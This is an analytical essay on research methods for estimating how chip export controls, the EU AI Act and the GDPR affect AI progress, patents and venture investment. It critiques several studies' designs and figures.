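Listed firms' revenue was 35% lower after one year and 82% lower after five, although the five-year figure comes only from firms listed before 2020. As a check, Albertson and colleagues repeatedly matched each listed firm with a similar one drawn from the same industry and averaged the results. The effects were in the same direction, and revenue fell fastest in electronics and computers.

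The finding that firms stayed solvent is weaker than it looks, because the study required at least three years of data after listing, so a firm that went bankrupt in the second year could not be in the sample. The fall in revenue may overstate what the controls cost China, since customers may have moved from listed firms to unlisted ones, lowering revenue in the first group and possibly raising it in the second.

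The study also cannot show how the chip controls affected AI. It measures financial outcomes, and the unlisted comparison firms are also in China, so the national chip controls apply to them too. At most, it shows that losing access to American suppliers can shrink a company severely. An AI lab with less revenue might still protect its largest training run and cut something else.

### Slower or more efficient?

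Some researchers, like Abiri, argue that such pressure makes firms more innovative. Albertson and colleagues cite several studies in which listed firms filed more patents and spent more on research relative to their size. They also cite a study which found that affected firms raised research spending by roughly 50% after a 2007 US rule on exports with possible military uses in China.

Research spending as a share of revenue is an unreliable measure here. If a firm keeps its research budget constant while its revenue falls by 58%, that share rises 2.4-fold. The studies of total research spending and patents do not have this flaw, but like the study of chip companies that Abiri cites, they do not measure the capability of AI models.

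The opposing view is that scarce compute slows the search for better methods. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in AI compute at 9 to 1 and argues that it lets American labs run more experiments in parallel. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses another disadvantage of scarce compute, which is that many new methods help more in larger training runs. In Davidson's invented example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵, so a lab with few chips would gain less from it.

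Estimates of the capability gap do not settle the dispute. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones on the ECI by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the gap could reach nine months. Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which puts the performance gap between the best models at 2.7% and counts 50 American models to China's 30. The 2.7% and seven-month figures can both be right because they use different scales. Epoch AI's series starts after the first controls, so it cannot show whether the controls widened the gap.

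### How better methods offset lost compute

A model trained with less compute is not necessarily less capable, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ a year from now.

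Suppose a lab plans a model of 10²⁶ operations and a rule leaves it with half that amount. It can wait until methods have become twice as efficient:

delay in years = ln(planned compute ÷ available compute) ÷ ln(yearly efficiency gain)

For half the compute and a sixfold annual gain, this is ln 2 ÷ ln 6 = 0.39 years, or 4.6 months. The table also covers a slower rate of progress and a cut in compute to one-ninth, matching the shortage Parrack describes.

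| Available compute | Efficiency improves 6× a year | Efficiency improves 3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| One-half | 4.6 months | 7.6 months |
| One-ninth | 14.7 months | 24 months |

The lab eventually trains a model as good as the one it had planned, but by then it would have trained a stronger one without the rule. Researchers can express the lost compute as a delay by measuring how much later the lab reaches the planned level of capability.

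The lab would avoid any delay only if the rule caused it to improve its methods faster. In Epoch AI's preferred fit, compute outside China grew 4.8-fold a year. A sixfold annual gain in efficiency makes that equivalent to 28.8-fold growth in compute. Chinese labs' compute grew only 2.9-fold a year, so they would need about a tenfold annual gain in efficiency, instead of sixfold, to keep pace.

We can use the same numbers to roughly check the claim that scarcity made Chinese labs unusually efficient. If only compute were improving, growing 4.8-fold a year, a ninefold shortage would put China 17 months behind. If methods also improve sixfold a year and both countries use equally good ones, the same shortage puts China ln 9 ÷ ln 28.8 = 0.65 years behind, or about eight months. This is close to the seven months that Epoch AI observed, so the gap can be explained without assuming that Chinese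 methods are better than American ones.

This calculation is crude because Parrack's ratio describes the two countries' total compute, not the compute used for individual models, and the growth rates only cover the period up to January 2025. Chinese labs may also have kept up partly through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Ahmed lists a crackdown on distillation among the current pressures on these labs. If the crackdown succeeds, the gap could widen even if the supply of chips doesn't change.

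### Training just below a legal threshold

Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The EU AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that level by the end of 2028. Anthropic supported a threshold of 10²⁶ in California as a starting point, but has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the higher threshold can miss strong models.

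A threshold gives researchers another way to detect a response, because developers who want to avoid the duties can stop just below it. Without such a response, the number of models should change smoothly as compute increases. Suppose the pattern from earlier years implies 10 models between 0.5 and 1 × 10²⁵ operations and 10 more between 1 and 2 × 10²⁵. If researchers instead find 15 below the threshold and 5 above it, developers probably kept about five models below it to avoid the duties. Economists call this pile-up bunching. As a placebo test, researchers can look for bunching at a level where no law sets a threshold, such as 4 × 10²⁵. This method needs accurate compute figures. Even a "confident" estimate for a model of 0.9 × 10²⁵ could be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.7 × 10²⁵, and errors that large would spread a real pile-up across both sides of the threshold. Epoch AI adds that developers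 are less likely to document smaller models publicly, so some models below the threshold may be missing from the data. Bunching would show that developers had changed their training plans, but they might have lost little capability if they used more efficient methods.

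## Comparing patents against a constructed comparison country

Developers keep most of their training runs secret, but patent offices publish applications in a standard form with dates and addresses, and their records go back decades. This makes patents a popular measure of local activity. Finding a comparison group for the EU is harder, because no single economy resembles it closely. The US, for example, differs from it in investment and industry as well as in regulation. Synthetic control addresses this problem by combining several countries into one artificial comparison country.

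### How synthetic control works

*Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie, 2021) illustrates the method by estimating how German reunification in 1990 affected West Germany's income per person. A simple average of other rich countries did not track West Germany's income even before 1990. A weighted average of Austria (42%), the United States (22%), Japan (16%), Switzerland (11%) and the Netherlands (9%) tracked it closely for the three decades before reunification. After 1990, West Germany fell behind this weighted average, and the gap is the estimated effect of reunification.

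The researcher begins with a donor pool, which is the list of countries that could go into the mix. It should leave out countries that adopted a similar rule, countries that the rule affects through spillover, and countries that had some large shock of their own. A computer then chooses a weight for each remaining country so that the mix matches the regulated country as closely as possible before the rule. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. The estimated effect in each later year is

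effect = regulated country's outcome − sum of (weight × outcome) over the donor countries

In the invented example below, the outcome is the number of AI patents per million people, and the rule starts in year 4.

| Year | Country A | Country B | Half A, half B | Regulated country | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 11 | 8 | 7 | −1 |
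| 5 | 6 | 14 | 10 | 8 | −2 |

Before the rule, the average of countries A and B moved in parallel with the regulated country, though neither did on its own. By year 5, the rule appears to have reduced patents by 2 per million people.

A close match can be a coincidence, especially if the data cover only a few years before the rule. A mix of donor countries cannot reproduce a country more extreme than all of them, and Abadie advises against using the method in that case.

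The researcher repeats the whole procedure for each donor country, pretending that it adopted the rule, to find out how large a gap chance can produce. These are called placebo tests because a country without the rule should show no effect. A gap of 4 points is much weaker evidence of an effect if the country's mix was already off by 3 points before the rule than if it was off by only 0.5. Abadie therefore ranks countries by the typical error after the rule divided by the typical error before it. The p-value is the regulated country's rank divided by the number of countries, including the regulated one. If it ranks first of 20, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

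Abadie also recommends repeating the analysis as if the rule had taken effect earlier. With German reunification moved to 1980, the mix still followed West Germany until about 1990, when a gap opened. Researchers can also remove each country from the mix in turn to see whether the result depends on one of them. Because the weights use only data from before the rule, researchers can publish them before seeing any results, which makes it harder to pick the weights that give the most convenient answer.

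### A synthetic European Union

Tomić and Dragičević (2026) applied the method to the EU's GDPR, AI Act and Green Deal (its climate programme) in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper. Their data cover 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. About 102,000 of these are in what they call core AI (neural networks, machine learning and systems that reason from stored knowledge). For the GDPR, they instead counted patents in computer security and cryptography, which they call privacy technology.

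The paper first compared patent growth before and after each set of rules. It then built a synthetic EU from a pool of eleven countries, using each technology's share of patents as the outcome.

| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Patents counted | Privacy technology | Core AI |
| Years compared | 2015–17 and 2019–22 | 2016–20 and 2021 |
| Growth in the EU | 22.6% | 97.9% |
| Growth in the US | 47.4% | 78.6% |
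| Growth in the rest of the world | 40.4% | 102.3% |
| Synthetic EU | US 70%, Japan 30% | US 50%, UK 22%, South Korea 19%, Switzerland 10% |
| Typical error before the rule | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| Estimated effect on share | −4.6 points | +3.8 points |
| Placebo rank | 3 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| p-value | 0.25 | 0.58 |

For the Green Deal, the closest mix of comparison countries was the US alone, which still matched the EU poorly because Europe already led in green technology. Tomić and Dragičević rightly don't treat the resulting 12.4-point difference as an effect of the policy.

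They conclude that none of the three packages suppressed innovation, and that regulation combined with public funding encouraged it. As partial evidence, they point out that EU patenting did not fall in absolute terms after any package. But AI patents were rising quickly everywhere, so this rules out only a very large negative effect.

### One year of data after a proposal

The paper dates the AI Act to 2021, when the Commission proposed it, and its comparison ends that same year, more than three years before any of the Act's duties applied. The proposal came out almost a third of the way through the year, and companies had presumably already done much of the research behind the patent applications they filed later in 2021. At most, the estimate describes an early response to a proposal. A second year of data may have been available, since the paper's figures on AI inventors run to 2022.

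Steady growth could also explain the 97.9% and the 78.6%. If AI patents had grown by 28% every year from 2016 to 2021, the 2021 figure would be about 98% above the average of the previous five years. At 23% a year, it would be about 78% above. European AI patenting may have been growing faster than American patenting since 2016, with no change in pace when the Commission proposed the Act. European AI patenting grew slightly more slowly than patenting in the rest of the world.

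Synthetic control is meant to deal with this problem, but here it shows no unusual change in the EU, which ranks seventh of twelve, in the middle of countries that had no AI Act. If the error of 0.050 is a share, like the estimate, then the synthetic EU typically missed the real EU by 5 percentage points before the proposal, which is more than the estimated gap of 3.8 points afterwards. The estimate is also suspiciously large, because core AI makes up only about 2% of all applications in the database.

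With twelve units, the smallest possible p-value is 1/12, or 0.083, so the result would have missed the usual threshold of 0.05 even if the EU had ranked first. Meeting that threshold requires at least 19 donor countries. A rank in the middle therefore cannot show that the Act was harmless.

The GDPR estimate has a different weakness, which is that its donor pool includes Norway and the UK, where the GDPR also applied. Neither country is part of the synthetic EU for that test, but both are wrongly counted in the placebo ranking. Two countries ranked ahead of the EU. If those were Norway and the UK, removing them would put the EU first of ten.

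Tomić and Dragičević accept that they cannot make stronger claims about the AI Act with only one later year of data. They also use other tests, which they argue lead to the same conclusion as synthetic control.

### Patent quality and inventors' addresses

One of those tests counts only patents classed as high-quality. Companies file many patents to block competitors or to protect themselves in lawsuits, so a fall in the total might only mean that they filed fewer of these. With the filter, EU growth in privacy technology after the GDPR rises from 22.6% to 70.9%, while US growth changes little, from 47.4% to 44.2%, which puts the EU ahead of the US instead of behind it. In core AI, the EU's lead widens slightly, with growth of 126.7% against 104.9% in the US.

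The filter keeps patents with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three. This measures international cooperation more than quality, since a team from Munich, Vienna and Paris passes while an equally good team from Boston, Seattle and Austin does not. The difference would not affect growth rates if it were constant, but EU research programmes often require partners from several countries, so more European funding could increase the number of "high-quality" patents without making any invention better. Counting later citations to each patent would be a more direct test of quality. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI patents from 2010 to 2023, shows that the choice of measure matters, since China leads in the number of patents and the US in citations.

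Another test concerns the claim that European talent leaves for America. Each patent records where the inventor lives and which organisation applied, so Tomić and Dragičević counted AI patents that crossed the Atlantic between the two:

| | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventor in the EU, applicant in the US | 33.5 | 72.2 | 76.6 |
| Inventor in the US, applicant in the EU | 80.9 | 101.2 | 98.3 |
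| Difference in the EU's favour | 47.4 | 29.0 | 21.7 |

The fractions arise because each patent is divided among its inventors. The researchers interpret the positive difference as a net flow of AI talent from the US to the EU, the opposite of a brain drain.

But a patent can appear in this table without anyone having moved. An American who works in a German company's Californian laboratory counts as a flow to Europe. If a French researcher moves to San Francisco and joins an American company, any later patents list an American address, so the move isn't counted. The table shows where companies run their laboratories, and by that measure the EU's advantage still fell by more than half in four years.

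### Policy signals and the legal date

Tomić and Dragičević also tested whether companies respond to a law itself or to the years of policy papers that precede it. For each technology, they kept a running count of EU policy documents, which reached 17 for AI by 2023. They then put this count and a variable that switches from 0 to 1 when the rule starts into the same regression to see which better explained EU patents.

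For AI, the document count's coefficient of +0.467 is highly significant, but the legal date's coefficient of −0.769 is not. Tomić and Dragičević conclude that companies responded to the gradual signal of EU policy. The result was similar for privacy technology, but the legal date mattered more for green technology.

Since the outcome is the logarithm of the number of patents, a coefficient of 0.467 means that each new EU document goes with about 60% more AI patents (e^0.467 = 1.60). A white paper from Brussels is unlikely to have that large an effect. A running total of documents can only rise, and AI patents rose steeply in the same years because the technology improved. More AI activity also gives officials more reason to write about AI. A placebo test could run the same regression on American patents. If EU documents predict those equally well, the count is only tracking the worldwide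 boom.

If Tomić and Dragičević are right about the signals, companies were already responding in the years used to build the synthetic EU, which distorts their other estimates. The start date would have to move back, perhaps to 2018, when the Commission published its AI strategy. Their own checks find signs of anticipation for the AI Act and a possible failure of parallel trends for the GDPR.

### Public money that arrived with the rules

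While regulating AI in these years, the EU also planned €43 billion of support for chips and about €15 billion for research in digital technology, industry and space. If AI patents rose, this funding may have caused the increase even if the rules slowed patenting.

Regression can separate two causes only when they move somewhat independently. Here the correlation between regulation and public support was above 0.95. A correlation of 0.95 makes each effect's margin of error about 3.2 times as wide as it would be if the two were unrelated, and Tomić and Dragičević report that their estimates became unstable. They say that the AI Act and Green Deal results reflect the combined effect of regulation and support, and that the GDPR, which had no matching support programme, is the clean test of regulation alone.

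This reading of the data is fair, but it leaves little evidence about AI regulation. The GDPR test counts patents in security and cryptography. Because the GDPR increased demand for privacy technology, even a large rise in those patents would not show that the law was harmless to AI.

### Where the 1.7% comes from

The paper's most quotable result is that regulation explains 1.7% of the gap in research spending between the EU and the US. It comes from a decomposition, which splits a difference between two places among several causes:

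share explained = effect of the factor × difference in the factor ÷ total gap

For example, if the US spends 1 percentage point of GDP more on research than the EU, and its larger high-tech sector accounts for 0.3 points of that, industry structure explains 30% of the gap. Tomić and Dragičević estimated the effects using data from 33 countries between 2005 and 2023.

| Factor | Share of the gap explained |
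|---|---|
| Fragmented capital markets | 51% |
| Industry structure | 48% |
| Public research spending | 34% |
| Venture capital | 12% |
| Market integration | 8% |
| Regulation | 1.7% (95% interval −4.0% to 9.7%) |

The shares add up to about 155%, so they don't divide the gap into separate parts. The paper attributes the excess to overlap between the factors, which is possible.

Regulation here is measured by the OECD's index of product market regulation, which covers matters such as state ownership, licences and barriers to new competitors. The index does not measure the GDPR or the AI Act, and no duty under the AI Act applied in any of the years studied. The outcome is not specific to AI either, since it includes research spending on cars and medicines. When regulation does harm through another factor, the table counts that harm under the other factor. If strict rules discouraged venture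 capital, the loss would appear in the 12% for venture capital.

The result supports the view, which Bradford shares, that most of the general gap between Europe and America has other causes, but it doesn't estimate how much AI rules slow AI progress.

Tomić and Dragičević also use research spending to answer the objection that patents are a biased measure. After the 2021 proposal, spending rose from 2.13% to 2.22% of GDP in the EU and from 3.21% to 3.55% in the US, so difference-in-differences would give an effect of −0.25 percentage points. They argue against this estimate because the gap had been widening since 2005 and did not widen faster after any of the rules. That is a good reason to doubt the estimate, but the EU's faster growth in AI patents may also be a trend that began before the rules.

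### The study behind "10.8% fewer"

Critics of EU regulation often cite a study with the opposite result. In *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*, an article for the Bay Area Council, a Californian business association, Leroe-Munoz reports that countries under the GDPR had 10.8% fewer AI patents, and later restates this as "AI innovation decreased by more than 10 percent".

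The figure comes from Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*. They used difference-in-differences to compare about 560,000 AI patents granted in the US to inventors from 48 countries between 2000 and 2019. They left out Japan, South Korea, Israel, Switzerland and two other countries because all six have privacy laws about as strict as the GDPR, so they belong in neither the treatment group nor the comparison group.

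The paper's estimate is relative to the comparison group and does not mean that European AI patenting fell. The 10.8% figure is also slightly too high, because it treats a coefficient on a logarithmic scale as a percentage. The coefficient of −0.108 implies 10.2% fewer patents (e^−0.108 ≈ 0.898). The same shortcut gives impossible results for larger coefficients. The paper reports "approximately 103% fewer" patents in EU countries whose cultures score low on indulgence, but the coefficient of −1.029 implies 64% fewer.

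The starting date is a more serious problem. The GDPR applied from 2018, but Yoon and colleagues count its effect from 2011, when the European Data Protection Supervisor set out plans to reform the EU's old privacy rules. They argue that inventors respond to an announcement before a law is passed, and they find no significant difference in trends between the two groups from 2003 to 2010. But the Commission did not propose the GDPR until 2012. That year, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and set off the boom in deep learning. If American and Chinese companies gained more from that boom than European ones, the data would show the same gap without any privacy law.

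Several checks by Yoon and colleagues make the result more credible. It held when they removed the countries with the most patents, which weakens the deep-learning explanation, when they counted AI publications or AI companies instead of patents, and when they moved the start date to 2016 or 2018. The date check adds less support than the others because a gap that widened steadily from 2012 would give a negative estimate with any of these dates.

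The estimated effect also varied widely within Europe. It was negative in countries with strong social hierarchies and positive in those with weak ones, and it varied with other cultural traits. Yoon and colleagues think culture affects how inventors cope with the law, but AI patenting may also have grown at different rates across Europe for reasons unrelated to privacy.

### Why the two studies disagree

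| | Tomić and Dragičević | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patent office | European | American |
| Patents used to test the GDPR | Privacy technology | AI |
| Start date for the GDPR | 2018 | 2011 |
| Japan, South Korea, Israel and Switzerland | In the comparison pool | Excluded |
| GDPR estimate | −4.6 points of share, not significant | About 10% fewer patents |

The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Both GDPR estimates are negative, though for different technologies. The positive result for AI patents in Tomić and Dragičević concerns the AI Act, and it could be correct even if the GDPR had lastingly reduced AI patenting, because a comparison that starts in 2016 cannot detect a loss that was already there. Suppose that without the GDPR the EU would have had 100 AI patents a year in 2016–20 and 198 in 2021, and that the GDPR has removed 10% of them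 every year since 2011. The actual figures are then 90 and 178, and growth is still 98%.

The choice of patent office also affects the comparison. American companies apply for European patents mainly on inventions they want to sell or protect in Europe. If EU rules made Europe a less attractive market, American applications to the European office would fall, and the EU would look better by comparison. The American office has the opposite problem, because its records leave out European inventions that nobody wanted to protect in the US. Counting only inventions protected in both places would avoid some of this bias.

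A third study, *Data-Biased Innovation*, has a more convincing design because it compares patent applicants by how much they depended on EU markets before the GDPR. According to VoxEU's *Redirecting AI* (2025), the study covers 57 countries and 76 industries from 2010 to 2021. The more exposed applicants moved from data-intensive AI methods to ones that need less data, and EU-based firms accounted for most of the change. Overall AI patenting in the EU also seems to have fallen, while established firms strengthened their position. These findings support the direction of the estimate by Yoon and colleagues, though not its exact size.

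### What patents miss at the frontier

A country's AI patents come mostly from large industrial companies. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) reports figures from the patent data company IFI Claims for US applications in 2025:

| Company | AI patent applications in the US, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Samsung | 682 |
| Google | 671 |
| Microsoft | 585 |
| OpenAI | 27 |
| Anthropic | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |
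| xAI | 0 |

Samsung filed 25 times as many patent applications as OpenAI, but this doesn't show that its models are better. Companies must publish how an invention works to patent it, and IFI Claims says that some AI developers prefer to rely on trade secrets. If a rule halved the patentable research at OpenAI and Anthropic, they would file 17 fewer applications between them. Samsung, Google and Microsoft together filed 1,938, so that drop would be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in the total.

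The patents that frontier labs file may reveal little about their models. PatentVest, a company that sells patent analysis, reports that Anthropic owns about 17 patent families (groups of applications for the same invention) but filed only about one itself, for an agent that operates a computer. Anthropic bought nearly all the rest, some of which began at IBM. In PatentVest's view, labs patent their products and keep the underlying science secret.

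Labs also change their minds about secrecy. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) notes that eleven OpenAI patents and applications appeared that year, and that the company was paying for faster decisions despite its reputation for avoiding patents. Such a rise reflects legal strategy rather than more invention, and regulation could cause it. If a law made developers disclose more about how they train their models, secrecy would protect them less and they would have more reason to patent. Patent counts would then rise even if the labs were inventing less.

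## Comparing investment and hiring

A frontier lab needs money and staff, but it can operate without patents. Investment and hiring may also respond to a rule sooner than patenting does, because an investor can abandon a deal long before anyone files a patent application. Funding rounds and job data are therefore useful measures of local activity, although both are easy to misread.

### American money in European start-ups

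The most useful model for a study of investment is *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which examines the GDPR using 97,717 venture capital deals from 2014 to 2019. Venture capital is money invested in young companies in return for part-ownership. Several investors often share a funding round, and the lead investor usually contributes the most and checks the company most closely. The researchers counted rounds per month in each American state and in 24 European countries, including the UK, which was still under the GDPR.

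They also sorted the rounds by whether the lead investor was American or European. A fall in European rounds after the GDPR took effect in May 2018 could have many causes, such as a weak economy. American investors know European law less well and find it harder to check whether a distant start-up complies, so if the GDPR caused the fall, they should have pulled back more than European investors did.

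The study uses a Poisson regression, a form of difference-in-differences suited to counts:

expected rounds = e^(state constant + month constant + β × D + economic controls)

D equals 1 for European countries after May 2018 and 0 otherwise. The β of −0.231 for rounds led by Americans means 20.6% fewer of those rounds, since e^−0.231 ≈ 0.794. The β for the amount invested converts to a percentage in the same way.

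| Type of funding round | Effect on number | Effect on amount |
|---|---|---|
| American lead investor | −20.6% | −13.2% |
| European lead investor | −13.0% | −4.5% |
| American investors only | −19.3% | −15.2% |
| European investors only | −8.8% | −5.7% |

American investors pulled back more. The top row compares American-led rounds in Europe with European-led rounds in the US. The row limited to American investors compares their investing in Europe with their investing at home, which is a more direct test of whether they lost interest in Europe.

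The estimated 13% fall in the amount is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 24%. The study's minimum detectable effect, the smallest true fall that it would have an 80% chance of finding significant, is about 2.8 times the standard error, or about 17%. For the number of rounds led by Europeans, it is about 18%. The paper describes the 13.0% fall in those rounds as not significant, but the study could easily have missed a real fall of that size.

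The other figure people quote is a loss of $1.6 billion a year. It is calculated from a 10% fall in the amount invested in rounds with any American investor, whether or not that investor led, rather than from the 13%. These rounds averaged $55 million per country per month, so the loss is $5.5 million × 24 countries × 12 months, or $1.58 billion. The 95% interval runs from a loss of about $3.1 billion to a very small gain. The $55 million average is also puzzling, because the paper gives a higher one, $59 million, for rounds led by Americans, which are only some of these rounds.

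Spillover may inflate all these estimates. Suppose American investors fund 100 rounds a year in Europe and 200 at home, and the GDPR leads them to move 10 of the European rounds home. European rounds fall by 10%, but US rounds rise by 5%, so the regression estimates a 14% fall.

### Which start-ups lost funding, and for how long

If privacy law caused the fall, the fall should be largest among companies that depend on personal data. American-led rounds fell by 25% for data-related start-ups, a group that includes AI companies, and by 15% for others. This difference is in the expected direction, but it is only about as large as its standard error, if the two estimates are independent.

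American-led rounds also fell more for new companies, dropping by 23% for start-ups that had never raised money before the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, and by 16% where an earlier lead investor was investing again. A new law adds less uncertainty for an investor who already knows the company. However, an earlier draft, *GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2019), found a pronounced effect on repeat investments too.

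The number of American deals in Europe was down by as much as 26% in the first ten months after GDPR took effect, but by only about 15% at the end of 2019. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) presented the researchers' first results only six months after the law took effect. Treating the early decline as permanent would have overstated the law's lasting effect.

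Part of the recovery may come from American investors joining rounds led by European investors, who could judge local compliance for them. The paper reports a 37 percent rise in joint rounds. The National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), gives the rise as 37 percentage points, which would be a far larger change. The summary also notes that the Data Catalyst Institute supported two of the four researchers.

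The study found no significant effect in 2016, when the EU adopted the GDPR. Investors seem to have reacted when the law began to apply. That timing is hard to reconcile with the patent study by Yoon and colleagues, which counts the GDPR's effect from 2011. Inventors and investors may respond at different times, but researchers studying either group should test more than one date.

### Applying the design to the AI Act

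The current version of the paper, by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), adds a third comparison. This tests whether industries that depend heavily on data lost more funding than other industries, and whether that difference was larger in Europe than in the US. In data-dependent European industries, funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by an estimated 19.2% in relative terms.

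This triple-difference design suits the AI Act better than a plain comparison of Europe with the US, because American AI companies have had their own investment boom since 2022. The exposed group could be companies that make high-risk systems, and the comparison group could be other AI companies. The figures below are invented numbers of funding rounds with American investors.

| | Before | After | Growth |
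|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk AI, EU | 100 | 96 | × 0.96 |
| Other AI, EU | 100 | 120 | × 1.20 |
| High-risk AI, US | 400 | 600 | × 1.50 |
| Other AI, US | 400 | 600 | × 1.50 |

In high-risk AI, the EU falls 36% behind the US (0.96 ÷ 1.50 = 0.64). European AI companies not covered by the high-risk duties also fall behind, by 20% (1.20 ÷ 1.50 = 0.80). Dividing 0.64 by 0.80 removes this general European weakness and leaves a fall of 20%.

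The triple-difference estimate is still wrong if investors moved money from high-risk companies to other European AI companies. Suppose the Act led them to move 12 rounds, and there would otherwise have been 108 rounds of each type. High-risk rounds then fall by 11%, from 108 to 96, while the total stays at 216. A study should therefore report the total as well as the triple difference.

Researchers would have to change some details of the GDPR study. The UK belongs outside the regulated group this time, though it is a doubtful comparison because many British start-ups sell in the EU. Funding databases do not label companies as high-risk, so researchers would have to classify them from descriptions of their products. They could test three dates: the 2021 proposal, the original 2026 deadline and the postponement proposed in November 2025. Investors deterred by the high-risk duties should have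 begun to return after the postponement was proposed.

Separating investors by nationality is still worthwhile. According to the European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025), EU investors provide most of the money in small early rounds for European AI start-ups, but their participation falls to 26% in deals above €25 million. If the AI Act deters American investors, as the GDPR seems to have done, the companies that need the most capital would lose the most funding.

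No study has yet applied the full design to the high-risk duties, which have not started. Two have looked for effects of the Act's announcement. Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, examined device approvals, patents and venture funding for AI in healthcare over six years. They found no sustained, statistically significant change, although average OECD figures differed between EU and non-EU countries. That difference could have many causes, and a single industry may have too few funding rounds for a study to detect a moderate effect.

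*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, used share prices around the April 2021 proposal. Companies with both a deeper EU presence and faster AI hiring earned higher returns than others, and the effect was stronger for high-risk AI. The interpretation is that experience with EU rules became more valuable. The result measures how companies did relative to each other, not the total effect across them. If the news lowered experienced companies' shares by 1% and everyone else's by 2%, the experienced companies would still have a higher relative return.

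### When one funding round outweighs the rest

AI funding is spread much less evenly across deals than venture capital was when the GDPR arrived. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* reports a mean deal size of $35.8 million in 2025 but a median of $5 million. Five deals brought in nearly $63 billion, about a quarter of the world total. In the UK, three deals made up about half of the year's AI funding.

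The EU total is just as sensitive to single funding rounds. EU companies raised $15.8 billion in 2025, and the French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion in one round, equal to about an eighth of that. Delaying one such round by a few months could therefore create or hide an annual change of 13%, the size of the GDPR estimate.

The estimated effect of a rule can depend on the measure chosen. Suppose a country's start-ups raise five rounds before a rule, of $2, $4, $5, $9 and $80 million, and four after it, of $2, $4, $5 and $189 million. Total investment doubles, but the number of rounds and the median round size both fall.

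| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 5 | 4 | −20% |
| Total amount | $100m | $200m | +100% |
| Median round | $5m | $4.5m | −10% |
| Geometric mean, from average logarithms | $7.8m | $9.3m | +20% |
| Total, counting at most $100m per round | $100m | $111m | +11% |
| Total, leaving out rounds above $100m | $100m | $11m | −89% |

Taking logarithms of round sizes reduces the influence of the giant round, but it works only for rounds that took place, so the start-up that raised $9 million before the rule and nothing afterwards drops out of the average. Leaving out rounds above a fixed size is worse, because the largest company's round was just below the limit before the rule and above it afterwards.

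Another problem is that many totals by country and month are zero, and zero has no logarithm. Some researchers add 1 to every value before taking logs, but then the result depends on the unit. If a country goes from no funding to one round of $1 million, the logged value rises by 0.69 if the data are in millions of dollars and by 6.9 if they are in thousands.

A Poisson regression suits the GDPR study because it accepts zeros and its percentage estimates do not depend on the unit of measurement. However, very large funding rounds still influence the result. In this example, the regression would give −20% for the number of rounds and +100% for the amount, the same as simple division.

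For start-ups in general, the best main measure is the number of funding rounds, with the total amount raised reported both with and without the largest few. The choice is harder for frontier AI, because the giant rounds that pay for the largest training runs matter most but are too few for reliable statistics. Recent counts are also often incomplete, because the OECD's data supplier tends to add small deals late. If it adds European deals later than American ones, Europe's latest figures will always look too low relative to America's.

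### What companies expected and what they did

Surveys are quicker than waiting for data, and their results are usually more pessimistic. In a survey about the draft AI Act, 51% of 113 European start-ups expected the law to slow their AI development, according to the French AI news site ActuIA. About 12%, or 14 companies, were considering leaving the EU or giving up AI, while nearly 16% expected the law to help them. AI Austria and seven other European AI organisations ran the survey, and the results went to members of the European Parliament, so start-ups that hoped for a milder law had good reason to stress the harm.

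The investor sample was tiny. ActuIA reports 7 venture capital funds, but Whittaker's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's note on the same survey, reports 15. The larger number fits the published results better, since 60% of the funds already knew about the law and 60% of 7 is not a whole number. Asked about their plans, 42% chose European start-ups that do not use AI, 36% start-ups outside the EU, and 15.8% more investment in EU start-ups. These shares roughly match 8, 7 and 3 out of 19 answers, so some funds probably gave more than one.

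The start-ups' forecasts also depend on what they thought the law would require. About a third believed their own system was high-risk, and another 15% were unsure, whereas the Commission had assumed that 5–15% of systems would be high-risk. Half of the start-ups put their costs at €160,000 to €330,000, but if many were wrong to think their systems were high-risk, they overestimated those costs. Because the high-risk duties have been postponed, nobody can yet compare the forecasts with actual spending on them.

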